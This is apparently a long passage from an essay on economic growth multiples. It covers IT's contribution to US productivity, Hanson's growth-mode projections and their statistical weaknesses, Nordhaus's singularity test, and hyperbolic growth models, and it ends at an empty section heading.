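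Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.7 percent in the second half. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a percentage point of this increase to the use of more IT equipment and software per hour worked, and about a quarter of a point to efficiency gains in making computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two-thirds of the increase.

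Other economists got different results. For computer hardware alone, Oliner and Sichel estimated a contribution of about 0.6 points a year in the late 1990s. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated 0.36 points, about double their figure for 1974 to 1995. Their estimate is lower partly because they count the services of owner-occupied homes as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the economy. They also assume that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Robert Gordon argued that the whole rise in trend growth came from making computers and none of it from using them. But he had at first estimated the whole rise at only 0.3 points after allowing for the business cycle.

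The method's weakest point is its assumption that computers earned the same net return as other capital. If companies wasted money on equipment during the boom, growth accounting overstates how much that equipment contributed to output. The method also explains only the immediate sources of growth, and Oliner and Sichel say it can't account for the 1970s slowdown.

### Where the boom came from and where it went

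The bureau's growth accounts show how the contributions changed. Their category of information-processing equipment is slightly too broad, since it includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Software has its own category.

| Contribution to growth in output per hour (points a year) | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Software and artistic works | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
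| Research and development | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other capital | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Workers' skills and experience | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| **Growth in output per hour** | **2.2** | **2.7** | **1.5** |

Growth fell by 1.2 points after 2007. Slower growth in information-processing equipment explains only 0.2 points of that, while slower TFP growth explains 0.7.

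Byrne and colleagues separate TFP growth in the industries that make IT from TFP growth in the rest of the economy, which was 0.14 percent a year between 1974 and 1995, 0.94 percent between 1996 and 2004, and 0.06 percent between 2005 and 2012. These changes account for about half of the acceleration and about half of the slowdown. Nordhaus also found that the rebound after 1995 was widespread, with only about two-fifths of it in what he called New Economy industries.

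The size of computers' effect on growth depends largely on why productivity jumped in shops, banks and other businesses that did not make computers. If it jumped because these businesses had learned to use computers well, growth accounting understates computers' contribution. If the cause was something else, computers may never have doubled the growth rate, even for nine years.

### A small share of the economy

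Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer revolution everywhere except in the productivity data. Economists call this the Solow paradox. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel proposed that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to have had much effect.

The industries that produce IT have also stayed small, never reaching 7 percent of nonfarm business output, according to Byrne and colleagues. To add 2 percentage points to growth in the whole economy, a sector of that size would need productivity growth of almost 30 percent a year. Chip makers may have managed that in the late 1990s, but chips were less than 1 percent of output.

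Rapid progress can even shrink a sector's share of the economy, because customers do not always spend more on a product as it gets cheaper. Computer hardware made up 1.1 percent of nonfarm business output between 1996 and 2004 and 0.4 percent between 2005 and 2012, though much of that fall came from factories moving abroad. Gordon (2013), in *U.S. Productivity Growth*, makes a similar point about manufacturing as a whole. Its productivity grew rapidly between 1996 and 2004, but its share of the economy had fallen from 30 to 10 percent since the war. Farming had a much greater effect on the economy because most of the world's people became farmers.

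This explanation fits the years before 1995 well but the slowdown after 2004 poorly. The income shares that Byrne and colleagues report for hardware, software and communication equipment add up to 3.3 percent between 1974 and 1995, 5.9 percent between 1996 and 2004, and 6.4 percent between 2005 and 2012. IT's share of income was therefore highest when growth slowed.

### Slow reorganisation

Electricity also took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. David suggested that businesses would have to reorganise similarly before computers made them more productive.

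Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this idea into the productivity J-curve. When a company retrains its staff and redesigns its work around a new technology, it spends money and labour on changes that official statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low during this period, and measured productivity growth is too high later, when the company benefits from the uncounted investment.

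The years after 2000 fit this pattern. The stock of computers grew 28.6 percent a year in the 1990s and only half as fast between 2000 and 2007, but growth in output per hour rose from 2.5 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 3.0 percent in 2000–2005. Companies may have been benefiting from changes they had made during the boom. They were also cutting costs after the recession of 2001, which could also have made output per hour grow faster.

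In 1999 Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, tried to measure the cost of disruption. He estimated that it was large enough to make computers' contribution to growth negative from the mid-1970s onwards, but that they would add about half a percentage point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated these costs, because even a mature computer system needs constant support and training. The boom ended, and from the mid-2000s growth was slower than it had been during the boom.

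Syverson remained more hopeful. His *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on the work of Byrne and his co-authors, shows that productivity growth during electrification also sped up, slowed at roughly the same point as in the computer era, and then sped up again. The recovery since 2019 fits that pattern, though a single precedent is weak evidence. Even a full repeat would not produce a large growth multiple. The first acceleration from electricity lasted only about a decade, and both accelerations are already included in the long-run average of 2.25 percent.

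### Weaker inventions and costlier research

Gordon's explanation is that computers were a lesser invention than electricity or the internal combustion engine. He argues that the IT revolution was mostly over by the mid-2000s, after raising growth for about a decade. Productivity data partly support him. American TFP grew 1.5 percent a year between 1905 and 1927, as factories adopted electricity, compared with 1.3 percent between 2000 and 2007. Output per hour also grew faster between 1947 and 1973 than it has since computers became common.

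Byrne and his co-authors disagreed that the revolution was over. They found that chip technology was still advancing rapidly, and projected growth in output per hour of 1.8 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent if faster progress in IT stimulated innovation elsewhere. The rate since 2019 is about midway between the two. That is faster than one would expect from Gordon's view, but neither projection was far from the historical average.

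It is also possible that inventions are as good as ever but take more research to produce. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found this pattern in fields ranging from computer chips to crops. The bureau's figures for all private nonfarm business are consistent with it. Between 1987 and 2024, the bureau's measure of the stock of research and development grew 4.7 percent a year, or more than fivefold, while TFP grew only 0.9 percent a year and its growth rate showed no clear upward trend. If research had stayed as productive as in 1987, TFP growth should have risen a great deal.

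In that case, computers may have prevented a decline. Byrne and colleagues estimate that IT added 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 2004 and 2012, more than a third of the total. Without it, growth would have been about 0.9 percent a year, though companies would presumably have spent some of their IT money on other useful equipment. We cannot tell from a growth multiple whether a technology did nothing or arrived just as the gains from older technologies were running out. The steady 2 percent growth in output per person may likewise reflect a series of new technologies, each making up for shrinking gains from the last.

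### Output that GDP misses

People get search engines, maps and video calls for free, and GDP counts little of their value, so growth since 1995 may have been faster than the official figures show. But the missing output would have to be enormous to change the multiple much. If the true multiple for 1995 to 2026 were 2 instead of 1, the official figures would now be missing about half of everything American businesses produce.

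Explaining only the slowdown after 2004 also requires a lot of missing output. Between 2004 and 2019, growth was 1.7 points a year lower than in the boom. If mismeasurement caused all of that gap, true output in 2019 was about 29 percent higher than measured output. That missing output would be more than four times the largest share that the IT-producing industries have ever had. Syverson examined the mismeasurement explanation in detail and rejected it, as did David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf.

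Statisticians do make errors in measuring new technology. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel reported preliminary evidence that official statistics had substantially understated the fall in chip prices, which would make measured real output too low. But they also cite an estimate by Robert Feenstra and colleagues that mismeasured trade prices created about an eighth of the acceleration after 1995, so part of the boom may not have happened.

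Official figures also missed improvements in earlier periods. De Long's allowance for new goods, for example, covers the light bulb and antibiotics as well as the computer. Correcting for mismeasurement therefore raises the computer era's multiple only if the mismeasurement has become worse since the previous era.

### Testing for accelerating growth

A technology that has had little effect on growth so far could still be pushing the economy towards ever-faster growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs that computers were doing this. He defines a singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in information technology and artificial intelligence cause economic growth to rise sharply.

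The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck. As computers get cheaper and more plentiful, their share of income falls and further improvements matter less and less. If the elasticity is above 1, their share keeps rising.

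Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves capital by 10 percent a year. With that elasticity,

capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital / labour)^0.2

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Each doubling of effective capital raises the ratio of capital's income to labour's by about 15 percent. Growth then speeds up for the same reason that computers' contribution rose in the 1990s: an input adds its income share times its growth rate. If effective capital grows 12 percent a year, output grows 4 percent a year when capital earns a third of income and almost 11 percent when it earns nine-tenths. Growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes.

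Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model and compared them with the data. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reports that four of the six failed because the best estimates had the opposite sign. Productivity growth, for example, should have been accelerating but was slowing. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was near, meaning none before 2100.

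More recent evidence is slightly less one-sided. Productivity growth has stopped slowing and returned to its long-run average, but the model predicts an acceleration. Workers' share of income in nonfarm business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The model predicts a falling labour share, but many other things could cause it, including weaker competition between companies.

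The income shares of IT capital are a more direct check on the model, and they give it little support. IT capital's total share rose by only half a percentage point between 1996–2004 and 2005–2012. Software's share rose from 2.8 to 3.75 percent, but computer hardware's fell from 1.5 to 1.1 percent even as hardware kept getting cheaper. IT capital that earns 6.4 percent of income is very far from dominating the economy. Software has grown faster since then, at 10.6 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, but even the 1990s boom, when it grew 13.9 percent a year, did not lead to lasting acceleration.

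### Two revolutions or three

Counting computers as a third revolution lowers the typical multiple. Hanson's figures of 250 for farming and 60 for industry have a geometric mean of about 120. Adding a multiple of 1 for computers lowers the mean to about 25. With low estimates of 1.9 for farming and 2.5 for industry, the mean falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

The claim that every economic revolution multiplies growth holds only if computers were not a revolution. They were arguably a late stage of industrialization, like electricity. But excluding them because growth did not jump makes the claim true by definition, so it gives no way to predict whether a new technology will raise growth. Choosing technologies by how widely people use them avoids this problem, but it brings in electricity and cars as well as computers, and American growth in output per person stayed near 2 percent through all three.

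A better defence is that it is too early to judge. The microprocessor is only 55 years old, and a multiple computed for the Industrial Revolution in 1830, seventy years after its first famous inventions, would have been only 1.2. British output per hour had grown only slightly faster since 1800 than between 1700 and 1760. But steam had barely spread by 1830 and had added almost nothing to growth, whereas IT was already adding about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth by the late 1990s, so slow adoption is a weaker explanation for IT's small multiple.

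## Hanson's projection from a sequence of growth modes

Hanson uses the term "growth mode" for an era in which output grows at one steady exponential rate. He calculated his multiples for farming and industry to guess at the next one. In June 1998, he told a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) that the economy might move within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, he preferred an estimate of about two weeks, reached within a century. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls his paper the main attempt to explore whether an even faster growth mode could follow the present one.

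### Adding up exponentials

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series for world output and replaced its oldest figures with the two genetic estimates of early population. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period.

His simplest model treats output as a sum of exponential terms:

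output in year t = A1 × 2^(t/D1) + A2 × 2^(t/D2) + ...

where each D is a doubling time and each A sets how large that term is at year 0. Every term grows at its own steady rate throughout. The slowest one dominates at first because it starts out largest, until a faster one overtakes it. Hanson chose the values that made the squared errors in the logarithm of output as small as possible, so that a miss of 10 percent counts the same in the Stone Age as in 1950.

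Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, and three terms fitted visibly worse. Each multiple in the last column is the previous doubling time divided by the current one.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 148 |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 267 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 3.9 |

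The growth multiple of 148 for hunting compares it with the evolution of animals. After animals became common in the fossil record, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson treats this as an earlier growth mode, though he concedes that brain size is not obviously a kind of output.

Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode was. It seems to be there only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a plain sum of growth modes allows. If this mode is skipped, the doubling time fell from 860 years under farming to 15 under industry, which gives industry a growth multiple of 57.

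The sum is hard to take literally because, as Roodman points out, it puts the beginnings of every later revolution among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. A term that doubles every 15 years also halves every 15 years going backwards. About five centuries before 1903, the industry term falls below the output of a single person, and in the year 1 it is 10^38 times smaller than in 1903. No real group of workshops or scientists could have grown steadily all that time. Hanson also suggests, more plausibly, that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology.

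### A transition of adjustable speed

To get rid of the unnamed mode, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can stand in for another. They call it constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's term, y is the new mode's, and a controls how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. When a = 1, the formula is again the plain sum. When a is very large, output equals the larger of the two terms, so the growth rate changes immediately when they cross. As a approaches 0, the transition slows without limit.

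The growth rate shows why:

growth = s × new rate + (1 − s) × old rate

s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When the two terms are equal, s is one half and the growth rate is exactly halfway between the old and new rates, whatever the value of a. A larger a makes s change faster, because the ratio s / (1 − s) grows at a times the difference between the two rates. Dividing a by ten therefore makes the transition ten times as long.

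Hanson fitted three modes this way. The last column gives the time s takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the larger term | Multiple | a | Length of transition (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 152 | – | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 246 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 144 | 0.094 | 430 |

Hanson reads the high value for farming as a sign that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. He thinks the low value for industry suggests that industry and the older economy helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. With a = 1, the industrial transition would have taken about 40 years instead of 430.

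The fit also implies that industry overtakes the old mode only in 2020. Much of the twentieth century's non-farm economy must then belong to the "old" mode, and Hanson admits that this counts against calling the two modes farming and industry. The late crossover means that nobody has yet observed the world economy doubling in 6.3 years, the doubling time the fitted curve approaches. The curve gives a doubling time of about 14 years for 2000 and gets nine-tenths of the way to its limiting growth rate only in the 2230s.

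The same 54 data points give an industrial multiple of 57 or 144, depending on the model. The two models fit almost equally well. Both have eight adjustable parameters, and the CES model's total squared error is only 8.5 percent smaller.

Hanson also looked for evidence in the history of science, reasoning that whatever drives the new mode should have been growing at the new rate before it was large enough to noticeably affect world output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He calls the match with the new mode's growth rate weak evidence, which is fair, because he had several measures to choose from and at least one was likely to grow at about the right rate.

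### From past modes to the next one

The projection also assumes that each transition's growth multiple is drawn independently from the same distribution. Dividing the present doubling time by any past multiple therefore gives a sample of what the next doubling time could be.

In the CES model, 6.3 years is 329 weeks:

- 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks, if the next multiple resembles farming's
- 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks, if it resembles hunting's (Hanson's rounding makes it 2.1)
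- 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks, if it resembles industry's

In the sum model, the starting point is 15 years and there are four multiples:

- 15 / 267 = 0.06 years, or 3 weeks
- 15 / 148 = 0.1 years, or 5 weeks
- 15 / 15 = 1 year
- 15 / 3.9 = 3.9 years

Hanson prefers the CES result, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from three multiples that happen to lie close together, one of which compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human population. The sum model fits history almost as well, but Hanson gives its range as 0.05 years (about three weeks) to 4 years.

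Hanson illustrates the change by assuming that the economy comes to double every 2.3 weeks and that the transition, measured in new doubling times, is as gradual as the industrial one was. If growth first rose noticeably in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. The arithmetic holds up because world output has doubled fewer than thirty times since the first humans, and thirty doublings at 2.3 weeks each take 16 months.

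Hanson dates the next transition by counting how many times output doubled during each mode. In the CES model, output doubled 8.9 times during hunting, 7.6 times during farming, and already more than 9.2 times during industry by 2000. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976, and if it had lasted for as many as hunting, in 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2072. The sum model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Counting doublings of each separate term instead of total output moves the CES dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

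The dates 1976 and 1996 had already passed when Hanson wrote, so they were not forecasts. They show that the industrial mode had already lasted longer than both earlier human modes by his preferred measure. This could mean either that the next transition is overdue, as Hanson later concluded, or that modes do not last for a similar number of doublings.

### Testing the curve

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow over the next century. Output actually grew by a factor of 37 in his series, while the sum model predicted 35 and the CES model 22. The CES model's error was only half a percentage point of growth per year, and it arose mostly because the model put the crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model's estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that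 his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates.

These are good results for a curve, but they are little evidence for the projection. Industry was well under way by 1900, so the data already included the mode whose growth Hanson was forecasting. He had also chosen four terms and the CES formula after seeing the twentieth century.

A harder test is to apply Hanson's method before industry began. Someone in 1700 with his CES figures would have had two multiples, 152 and 246. Dividing farming's 909-year doubling time by them gives doubling times of 6.0 and 3.7 years for the next mode. World output has doubled every 20 years since 1961, according to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, so the method would have overstated industrial growth three- to fivefold. It would also have predicted industry more than a thousand years too late,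 if the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting. But the forecaster would have correctly expected a huge acceleration when hardly anyone else did.

Growth since 2000 can be used to test the models' forecasts. With the fitted values in the growth formula, the CES model predicts that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, or 5.2 percent a year. The sum model predicts a factor of about 2.4. According to Roodman, output doubled, which is 3.6 percent a year. Hanson's series includes De Long's allowance for new goods, but adding 0.7 percentage points to Roodman's rate for this still leaves growth almost a point below the CES forecast.

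The "2020 shift" was the midpoint of a slow transition, not the date when the economy would start doubling every six years. At that midpoint, the CES curve has output growing 5.5 percent a year and doubling in 12.5 years. By Hanson's later figures, world output has doubled only every 24 years on average since 1980, so growth was slowing during decades when the curve had it speeding up. To reach the 6.3-year doubling time, the world economy would have to grow about 11 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, even in advanced economies, though they expect a continuing explosion in AI capabilities.

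Hanson also tested the model against prehistory in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*. He says it implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that support gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. But these finds do not measure growth rates. The smooth start he describes also does not match his own fitted curve, in which the switch to farming is abrupt and growth in 10,000 BCE is only about 1.02 times the hunting rate.

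### A week to a month

Most readers know the projection from Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He says there that growth could speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

Those numbers should have given a projection of three weeks to three months, since 15 years is 783 weeks, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives 3 and 13 weeks. Using the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, comes closer, giving 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. But the multiple of 60 assumes a doubling time of 15 years. With 6.3 years, the industrial multiple is 144.

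The mismatch matters because the present doubling time enters the calculation twice. If the next multiple equals industry's, and farming's doubling time was 900 years, then

next doubling time = D / (900 / D) = D² / 900

where D is the present doubling time. A longer D means that growth has further to go and also that the last jump was smaller.

| Present doubling time (years) | Where it comes from | Industrial multiple | Next, if industry's multiple recurs | Next, if the multiple is 250 |
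|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | Limit of the CES curve | 143 | 2.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 15 | *IEEE Spectrum* article | 60 | 13 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 20 | World output since 1961 | 45 | 23 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 24 | World output since 1980 | 38 | 33 weeks | 5 weeks |

With growth as measured since 1980, Hanson's method projects a doubling time of between five weeks and almost eight months, which is still far faster than any in history. But if the next revolution speeds up growth by the same multiple as industry did, using a current doubling time of 6.3 rather than 24 years changes the projection by a factor of more than 14. The choice between those two figures doesn't depend on anything about the next revolution.

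The article's date for the next transition has a similar problem. Hanson counts ten doublings so far in the industrial era and says that if it lasts for 16, as brain growth did, the next transition should come by around 2075. Six more doublings would take until 2098 at 15 years each, or until about 2150 at 24 years each. For them to finish by 2075, output has to double every 11 years, which is roughly the rate on the CES curve because growth on that curve keeps accelerating.

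### What two cases can support

Even if Hanson is right that each multiple is an independent draw from one distribution, the range from 60 to 250 has only a one in three chance of containing the next multiple. Whatever the distribution looks like, each of three draws is equally likely to be the middle one, so the newest falls between the two older ones a third of the time.

Getting a range with a better chance of being right takes an assumption about its shape. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, suits quantities that vary by large factors. The logarithms of 250 and 60 are 5.52 and 4.09. Their mean is 4.81, which corresponds to a multiple of 122, and their standard deviation is 1.01. The 80 percent prediction interval runs from the central value divided by k to the central value times k, where

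k = exp(t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n))

and n is the number of cases. The factor t allows for having estimated the spread from so few of them. With two cases it is 3.08, so k is 45 and the interval runs from about 3 to 5,500.

A multiple of 3 would shorten a 15-year doubling time to five and a half years, and a multiple of 5,500 would shorten it to one day. The same calculation gives an 8 percent chance that the next multiple is below 1, which would be a slowdown. The central value of 122 corresponds to a doubling time of about six weeks, but there is very little evidence for six weeks over six months.

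Hanson would object that he has more than two cases. The table shows the same calculation with the multiples from each of his fitted models, including the one that starts from animal brains.

| Past multiples | Central value | 80% interval | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 60 | 122 | 3 to 5,500 | 1 day to 5.5 years |
| 152, 246, 144 (CES model) | 175 | 92 to 330 | 1 to 3.6 weeks |
| 148, 267, 15, 3.9 (sum model) | 39 | 1 to 1,500 | 4 days to 15 years |

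The CES row gives almost exactly "a week to a month" because it counts brain evolution as a third case and uses an industrial growth rate that the world has never reached. The sum model has more cases, but its interval is wide because it splits industry into two smaller jumps. The lower end of that interval implies almost no acceleration.

All three rows also leave out uncertainty in the past multiples. Cohen's estimate of Pleistocene growth implies a range for farming's multiple with a low end of 26, and Maddison's world totals since 1000 give a multiple of 10 for industry. With those two multiples, the central value would be 16 and the next doubling time about 11 months.

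### Inventions that left no jump

Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that whatever caused the past transitions was far more potent than fire, writing, computers or plastics. He argues that most innovations arise within an era and don't change its growth rate. But he identifies the potent innovations only by the faster growth that followed them. Printing, electricity and computing don't qualify because growth did not speed up after them.

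The inventions Hanson leaves out were significant. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who had been told in 1970 that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper would have predicted that American growth would continue at 2 percent.

How much this selection matters depends on the forecast. Past arrivals of new modes are a reasonable sample for estimating how fast growth would be if another arrived. But estimating whether a particular technology will bring a new mode also requires counting the technologies that didn't. Hanson's multiples help estimate how fast the economy would grow in a new mode, and his counts of doublings help estimate when that mode would arrive, but neither gives the probability that the next important invention will start one.

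Even the estimate of speed is probably somewhat biased. A new mode that only doubled or tripled the growth rate would be hard to detect in 54 rough data points, and a curve with only a few terms would blend it into the neighbouring modes. This happened to the 58-year mode when Hanson changed formulas, and a single multiple of 144 replaced multiples of 15 and 3.9. If small jumps tend to be lost this way, the remaining ones will be too large on average.

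Counting computers as a third case, with a multiple of 1, widens the 80 percent interval to between 0.05 and 13,000, which is too wide to be useful for forecasting.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (March 1998), Hanson gives a way to judge technologies without looking at the growth that followed. He argues that a technology must greatly raise the return on the worst investment anyone still makes to make growth explosive. Improving the best projects does not help much, because investors race to be first and use up the extra profit by starting early. The technology must therefore make nearly every kind of capital more productive, or whatever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. For example, he says that electricity that cost nothing to generate would make little difference at first, because most of the price of electricity is for delivery.

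Hanson thought that no single technology had yet met these conditions, but that the combined effect of many might. In his model, explosive growth requires people to invest nearly all their income in producing more, counting spending on education and other skills and adjusting for benefits that go to people other than the investor. He estimated that this adjusted share rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, and that on the same trend it would approach 100 percent around 2150. His figure for 1750 rests on two countries and, he warns, a very crude estimate of growth. About two months later he announced the growth modes and said a transition might come within 50 years.

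### Hanson's defence and later views

"We would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue," Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum, but he thinks it just as foolish to ignore them. Although past transitions are rare, he considers them among the few concrete guides to what another would be like. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century, a milder claim than in the May 2000 abstract. The opening of the magazine article is bolder than that of his last draft, where he wrote that the economy of our grandchildren "may follow" a break as dramatic as the farming and industrial revolutions. The published version says he expects it to.

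Hanson makes the general case for taking an outside view in *Outside View of Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias. An inside view forecasts an event by imagining in detail how it might happen, while an outside view uses the record of similar events. He argues that people trust their inside views too much because they forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. He expects them to insist that the next transition is an exception, as investors once insisted that internet companies were.

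It is hard to decide which events are similar. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls disputes over this "reference class tennis". Hanson and another blogger both took an outside view of the next transition. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and predicted enormous growth, while the other blogger grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true, and predicted that nothing would happen. Hanson replied beneath the essay that he had offered many arguments besides projecting a new jump from the last three.

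Hanson's main additional argument is about labour. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he observes that an ordinary factory produces goods worth its own cost within months. The economy could double every few months if factories could make everything they need, but they also need people, whose numbers take decades to double. Machines able to replace workers would remove that limit. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that an economy run by ems, computer copies of human brains, would double roughly every month. The labour argument supports very fast growth much better than the sequence of modes does, because it explains why growth would be fast. It also makes the result depend on how completely machines replace people, which cannot be inferred from past growth multiples.

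Hanson has long expected such machines to be far off. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away. Later, when the language model GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 for its arrival and said he was fairly sure human-level AI would not come within thirty years.

Meanwhile his expectations for this century have reversed. In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, from 2023, he argues that the rate of innovation rises and falls with the size of the economy. Birth rates are low enough that world population will soon peak, and after that, he thinks, the economy will shrink and innovation will nearly stop. Overcoming Bias has his estimate of how much innovation is left:

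years of innovation left = years until the peak + D × log2(1 + H / D)

where D is the doubling time of output before the peak and H is the time output takes to halve afterwards. With the peak 30 years away, D at 24 years and H at 60, the answer is about 73 years' worth at the recent pace.

In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson's default forecast is now several centuries of decline, beginning in about 40 years, with only an "off chance" that human-level AI arrives first. He had mocked science fiction in which technology stands still for centuries, and writes, "I now see that the joke is on me." The forecast is compatible with his growth modes, since a shrinking economy would not complete the doublings that he once expected to bring on the next mode.

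## The view that growth accelerates with the size of the economy

Hanson's projection assumes that history divides into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Other economists have fitted much the same history with a single curve, known as hyperbolic growth, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If this view is right, the farming and industrial eras were parts of one long acceleration, and a growth multiple mostly reflects where someone chose to divide the data. The curve also gives a stranger forecast than Hanson's, since it predicts infinite output within decades.

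### How rising growth leads to infinity

The equation behind the curve is

g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so an economy ten times larger grows 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast.

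To see how long such growth can last, it helps to track y^(−B) instead of y. Output rises at a rate of g × y, which is s × y^(1+B), and calculus then gives a simple result: y^(−B) falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. The wait is y^(−B) / (s × B) years, which simplifies to

time left = 1 / (B × g)

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6 percent a year. With B at 0.55, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (0.55 × 0.036), or about 50 years. The next doubling would take 16 years and the one after it 11. Each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into the 50 years.

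In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population data. They announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, remarks that they were presumably joking. In December 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Output cannot become infinite, so growth must depart from the curve before the date when the equation says it would. Roodman suggests that by then growth would be affected by several factors the equation omits: the time inventions take to spread, changes in how much people invest, and the limited flow of usable energy. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

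### Multiples without revolutions

On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate at any date is 1 / (B × years left). The average rate between two dates is

average growth = ln(years left at start / years left at end) / (B × years between)

Take a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, which is Roodman's central estimate, and cut it at 1820:

- Before 1820: ln(12,046 / 227) / (0.55 × 11,819) = 0.00061, or 0.061 percent a year.
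- After 1820: ln(227 / 28) / (0.55 × 199) = 0.019, or 1.9 percent a year.

The growth multiple is 31, although the curve has no break in 1820. B cancels out, so every hyperbolic curve that goes to infinity in 2047 gives the same multiple. The table compares the curve with Roodman's actual series for several choices of dates, with every new era ending in 2019.

| Old era | Break | Multiple in the actual series | Multiple on the curve |
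|---|---|---|---|
| from 10,000 BCE | 1500 | 24 | 21 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1700 | 35 | 26 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1820 | 45 | 31 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1950 | 56 | 45 |
| from 1 CE | 1820 | 19 | 9 |
| from 1000 CE | 1820 | 10 | 6 |
| from 1700 CE | 1820 | 4 | 3 |

The curve reproduces how multiples depend on dates, including their steep fall when the old era starts later. It also accounts for much of their size. With a break at 1820, the actual multiple is about one and a half times the curve's if the old era starts in 10,000 BCE, and about twice the curve's if it starts in the year 1. This comparison somewhat favors the curve, because the date of 2047 comes from a fit that includes two centuries of industrial growth.

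### More people and more ideas

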